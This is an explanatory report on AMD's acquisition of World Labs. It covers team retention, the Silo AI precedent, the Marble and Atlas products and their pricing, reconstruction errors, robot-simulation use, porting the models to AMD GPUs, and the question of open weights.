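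Departures could narrow the research faster than deadlines would. In a team of 70, perhaps only two or three people fully understand a particular part of a model. Some of them may have made enough money from the sale to stop needing a salary, although unvested shares would give them a reason to stay.

California law does not let employers stop most staff from joining a competitor, so a researcher could leave AMD for Nvidia or start a new company. The law makes an exception for owners who sell their shares in a business, so AMD could have asked the founders to agree not to compete. Neither company mentioned such an agreement when announcing the deal.

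Li has moved between universities and companies before. She joined Google Cloud as chief scientist of AI in 2017, while on leave from Stanford, and helped launch Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019. This is only weak evidence that she will leave AMD early, because she did not bring an entire company with her to Google.

### What happened to Silo AI

Silo AI is the most useful precedent, because its researchers have been part of AMD for more than two years. AMD put the team in the Artificial Intelligence Group and said Peter Sarlin, Silo AI's chief executive, would continue to lead it. World Labs reports to Su more directly than Silo AI's team did.

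In the summer of 2026, the team was still working under the name AMD Silo AI, and it still worked with outside companies as it had before the purchase. AMD described a project in which the team and F-Secure, a Finnish security company, were exploring how to divide AI tasks between a user's device, private servers and the cloud while keeping personal data secure.

Silo AI also continued to develop models, though perhaps less ambitious ones. Silo AI and its university partners trained the original Poro language model from scratch. For Poro 2, released in 2025, AMD Silo AI and its partners further trained Meta's Llama models in Finnish. World Labs' research could narrow similarly if the team began adapting other developers' models instead of training its own. But the change at Silo AI may have had nothing to do with AMD, since adapting a good open model is much cheaper than training one from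 scratch.

AMD has not published how many Silo AI researchers stayed. That number would be better evidence, because a team can keep its name and projects after many of its original members have left.

### The first weeks after the closing

World Labs' team seems to have changed little so far. Reports from the first week after the announcement, including those by Evertiq and 虎嗅网, mention no new hires or departures. They also describe the work with AMD's engineers only in general terms and name no joint project.

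Su visited South Korea in October, while the World Labs purchase was still pending, and met the heads of Samsung's chip business and SK hynix, as well as 13 Korean AI chip and software companies. 권 reports that some people in the industry thought Su was there partly to discuss robotics projects connected with World Labs, but the companies disclosed no specific plans.

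## World Labs' models and products after the closing

World Labs opened Atlas, its newest model, to the public on 12 November 2026, and AMD completed its purchase of the company the next day. Most of the changes customers could see, such as new tools and prices, came with Atlas, which World Labs had announced before it agreed to the sale.

### What World Labs offered

| Product | What it does | Status at the closing |
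|---|---|---|
| Marble | Makes 3D scenes from text, images or video | Open to everyone since November 2025 |
| World API | Lets other companies' software use Marble | Public since January 2026 |
| Atlas | Generates images, videos and 3D scenes, and reconstructs real places | Open to everyone since 12 November 2026 |
| Frameboy | Streams views from Atlas as the user moves | Research preview since 5 November 2026 |
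| RTFM | An earlier, lighter real-time model | Research preview since October 2025 |
| Spark | Displays 3D scenes in a web browser | Version 2.0 since about April 2026 |
| Robot simulation | Turns recordings of real tasks into training environments | Described in July 2026, with no public price |

Most of these dates come from World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the index of the company's posts.

The World API is an application programming interface, which lets one program request work from another. Fenestra uses it to turn architects' sketches into spaces that designers and clients can walk through together, according to World Labs' *Announcing the World API*. Companies like Fenestra depend on World Labs more than someone who makes an occasional scene does, because part of their product would stop working if AMD withdrew the API.

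### From a photograph to an exported file

An architect can upload one photograph of a café to Marble and explore the resulting scene in a browser. Marble estimates the shape of everything in the picture and generates the parts the photograph doesn't show, such as the wall behind the photographer.

The scene consists of Gaussian splats, which are tiny, semi-transparent blobs of color. Where many overlap, they look like a solid object. A profile of World Labs includes an image made from 7 million splats. In its simplest form, each splat needs 14 numbers: three for position, three for size, four for orientation, three for color and one for opacity. At four bytes per number, 7 million splats take 392 megabytes before compression. Spark makes large scenes quicker to open by streaming them at different levels of detail.

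A scene made with Marble 1.1 costs 1,500 credits, according to World Labs' *Choosing a model*. At the World API's rate of 1,250 credits to the dollar, that is $1.20. The larger version, Marble 1.1 Plus, costs another 300 credits for each extra block of space, up to five blocks. World Labs found that, as of late June, scenes made with Marble 1.1 Plus through the API had cost a median of $1.28 and at most $2.48.

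The architect can export the café as splats or as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. Game engines and most design programs work best with meshes. A mesh also gives a game a solid surface for calculating collisions, whereas a character could fall through a floor made only of splats. A high-quality mesh costs another 3,500 credits, or $2.80, which is more than the scene itself.

Exported splats are not in meters, so an architect has to convert them using two numbers that World Labs supplies with each scene, a scale factor and a vertical offset. If a doorway is 1.4 units high and the scale factor is 1.5, the real doorway should be 2.1 meters high. If the floor then sits 0.3 meters above zero, the offset lowers the whole scene by 0.3 meters.

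### What users can edit

At its launch, Marble let users extend part of a scene or join several scenes, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. They could also arrange simple shapes with a tool called Chisel, then have Marble add the appearance.

Atlas has a newer version of Chisel in which an AI agent does much of the building. In *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*, Zhang (2026) tried it with a childlike sketch of houses, a tree and a winding path. Chisel first produced a reference image. The agent then built a plain gray model of the scene, cut doors and windows, placed cameras, and checked for mistakes such as floating objects. Zhang could ask for changes in ordinary language, such as adding a late-night food stall, before paying for the finished images.

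Atlas comes with three other tools. Viewfinder creates new views and camera paths from photographs, Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene, and Splats to Mesh converts the scene to a mesh for use in a game engine.

### Where the output fails

The models' most important weakness is that they invent whatever their input doesn't show. In a World Labs demonstration, Atlas reproduced a garden accurately from one photo but made up the rest of the property. A second photo corrected the cottage next to the garden, but Atlas still invented the main house until it received a third. An invented house may be fine for a film set, but it would be a serious error in a building survey, and the finished picture might not reveal it.

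More photographs help, and Viewfinder accepts up to 64 inputs, but the measurements are still approximate. World Labs tested Atlas on seven sets of scenes, comparing where it placed each point with the point's true position. The average error was about 2.5 percent, or roughly 10 centimeters for a wall four meters away, against 2.9 percent for the best of five specialized models. Atlas did much worse on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, where the error was 6 percent. One of the specialized models also beat it on another of the seven sets.

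World Labs also asked outside raters which of two videos better followed a planned camera movement. The raters chose Atlas over five other models 75 to 94 percent of the time. The comparison favored Atlas because it received the exact camera path as data, while the other models received a description in words. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the other models.

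Splats record only how a place looks, so a door in a splat scene is a patch of color that will not open. Light and shadow are usually part of that color, so if a user deletes a lamp, the light it cast on the table stays unless a tool such as Relight corrects it.

### Simulating a robot's work

For robotics, World Labs combines its 3D models with the kind of simulation SceniX developed, in a process it calls "real-to-sim-to-real". Engineers record a real task, rebuild it in simulation, train a robot there and then test the result on a real machine.

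The simplest case is a robot that only has to navigate. World Labs filmed two large spaces with a phone and gave Atlas 24 frames from each video. Atlas reconstructed the spaces. As a simulated robot moved through them, Atlas generated the color images and distance readings that the robot's sensors would have produced.

Handling objects requires more information. To practice opening a drawer, a robot needs a drawer that slides, stops and resists being pulled. World Labs has used a few recordings to build simulations with rigid, jointed and soft objects. Engineers can then vary the task. Ten objects, ten starting positions, five kinds of lighting and four backgrounds would turn one recorded task into 2,000 versions, which would take a long time to set up by hand.

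The models' usual mistakes matter more in robot training than in a film. If Atlas generates a nonexistent passage behind a shelf, a robot may learn a route it can't take. An error of a few centimeters could make the robot miss a handle. The only way to be sure is to try the result on a real robot.

World Labs has shown its robot simulation work but does not appear to sell it as an ordinary product. On 16 November, its homepage listed the four Atlas tools and a developer API but no robot simulator. Robotics customers may have private agreements with the company.

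### What has changed for customers

World Labs had published nothing about the closing on its research and news page by 29 November. EconoTimes' account of AMD's completion statement mentions no changes to products, prices or support either. This leaves customers with some facts from around the time of the closing and several open questions:

| Matter | Latest known position | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
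| Availability | Atlas is open to everyone | How long Marble and the World API will keep running |
| Prices | Atlas uses credits, with 10,000 free for new users | Whether AMD will keep these prices |
| Terms | An agreement with World Labs, dated January 2026 | Whether AMD will replace it |
| Brand | The World Labs name and website remain | Whether the products will take AMD's name |
| Data | No new policy announced | Whether AMD's staff can use customers' photos and scenes |
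| Support | Tutorials, documentation and a Discord community | Who will provide support, and for how long |

Atlas was still available after the closing. *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) described it on 17 November as newly released and recommended it for design and simulation. It may work less well in some regions, as Zhang could register with a Chinese phone number but advised users to select the United States or Canada as their region to avoid problems.

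Marble's future is less clear. World Labs said in September that Atlas would power future versions of Marble, which suggests that it planned to keep the name. By 16 November, however, the main button and the developer link on its homepage both led to Atlas. The developer link had previously led to the World API platform. World Labs has not said that it will retire the older API, but companies that built products on it would be wise to find out how much work moving to Atlas would take.

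The new prices also predate AMD's ownership. According to Zhang, a frame in Viewfinder costs 50 credits and a complete splat scene costs 5,000, so the free credits pay for 200 frames or two scenes. These prices are hard to compare with Marble's because a credit may not be worth the same in both products. When Marble launched, subscriptions cost $20 to $95 a month, or about $1.27 to $1.67 per scene for a customer who used the full allowance.

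World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) are an agreement between the user and World Labs Technologies, Inc. A company that is acquired whole usually continues to exist as a subsidiary and its contracts remain in force, so customers would not have had to sign anything on 13 November. AMD could also introduce new terms without requiring a signature, as the January version took effect for anyone who kept using the service after its start date.

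Data ownership covers both who owns and may sell a finished scene and who may see or reuse the material a customer uploads. At Marble's launch, commercial rights to scenes came with the $35 subscription but not with cheaper ones. A manufacturer that filmed its factory to train robots might have been comfortable sharing the video with a small start-up, but not with a chip company that also supplies its competitors. AMD now controls World Labs, which holds such material, and neither company has announced what AMD may do with it.

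By 16 November, the link for job applicants on World Labs' website led to AMD's careers page, the clearest sign on the site of its new owner.

### Moving the models to AMD Instinct

AMD does not have to retrain World Labs' models to run them on its own GPUs, because a trained model is mostly a huge set of numbers, called weights, which work on any brand of chip with enough memory. Adapting the software that performs the calculations is the difficult part.

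Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so this code often needs few changes to move from one to the other. The framework relies on libraries of standard operations. Nvidia's cuDNN speeds up common neural-network calculations, and its NCCL moves data between GPUs. AMD's equivalents are MIOpen and RCCL. World Labs describes Atlas as a transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers mainly perform large matrix multiplications, which both chipmakers have spent years making fast, so most of Atlas should be fairly easy to move to AMD GPUs.

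Custom code is harder to move to AMD GPUs. Developers write their own routines, called kernels, when the standard libraries are too slow for an unusual step. AMD's HIP tools can translate much of the code written for Nvidia's CUDA, but the translated code may still depend on details of Nvidia's hardware. For example, Nvidia GPUs run threads, the small parallel parts of a calculation, in groups of 32, while Instinct GPUs use groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may leave half of each group idle on Instinct, or mix up results that should stay separate.

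Number formats can also cause errors. To save memory, developers often store each weight in eight bits. AMD's MI300X GPU uses a slightly different version of one common eight-bit format, in which the same bits usually represent half the value they would on Nvidia's H100. If the software does not correct for this, the model will run at full speed but produce nonsense. AMD adopted the common version in its newer MI355X.

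After the model works, engineers have to make it fast, which can take longer than the first steps. In an invented example, a frame takes 60 milliseconds on an Nvidia GPU, with 50 for matrix multiplications and 10 for a custom kernel. On an AMD GPU, the multiplications take 45 milliseconds but the translated kernel takes 40, for a total of 85. That is fewer than 12 frames per second, and Frameboy streams up to 15. If engineers rewrite the kernel to run in 12 milliseconds, the total falls to 57, slightly less than on the Nvidia GPU.

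Frameboy is probably the best test of the joint work, because World Labs has heavily optimized the version of Atlas behind it. World Labs says Frameboy needs a powerful cloud server and "is not cheap" compared with displaying a scene on the user's own device, so cheaper computing would make a real difference to the product. World Labs did not say which company made the GPUs.

Measured results are scarce. World Labs gave no speeds or costs when it described the partnership in September, and its technical posts on Atlas and Frameboy report no results on Instinct. The companies demonstrated Marble running faster on AMD chips in January, but a useful comparison would also need the price of the hardware and the quality of the images. Atlas, for example, refines each image in several steps. A developer can roughly halve the time by halving the steps, with some loss of quality, even if the chip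 and its software stay the same.

Moving to AMD's chips would not affect some of World Labs' products. Exported scenes run on the customer's device, whatever GPU it contains. The agent in Chisel uses Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, so Google decides which chips run it.

### Open models and proprietary products

World Labs promised "widely accessible open models" in September, but it has not yet announced that customers can download the weights of Marble or Atlas. At the closing, both models were available through the company's websites and APIs.

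World Labs has made Spark open source, but Spark only displays scenes that already exist. World Labs loses little by sharing the code, and doing so encourages people to use splats. Publishing Atlas, however, would let other companies offer the same service without paying World Labs.

World Labs has not explained what it means by "open" or "widely accessible." A developer of an open model may publish only the weights, which lets others run and adapt it. It may also publish the training code and data, which would let them check how the model works or build a similar one. "Widely accessible" could describe an API that anyone can pay to use.

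AMD has more reason than an independent start-up to publish the weights. If 10,000 customers each paid $95 a month, World Labs' subscriptions would bring in $11.4 million a year. AMD's data-center business brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. A popular open model tuned for AMD's Instinct chips might increase their sales, and even a small increase would be worth more to AMD than the subscriptions.

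The argument for keeping the best models closed is that Atlas is a large part of what AMD bought, and rivals, including Nvidia, could study and adapt it if AMD published it. AMD seems most likely to compromise by publishing smaller or older models and selling access to the newest ones, as many AI developers already do. Neither AMD nor World Labs has announced such a plan.
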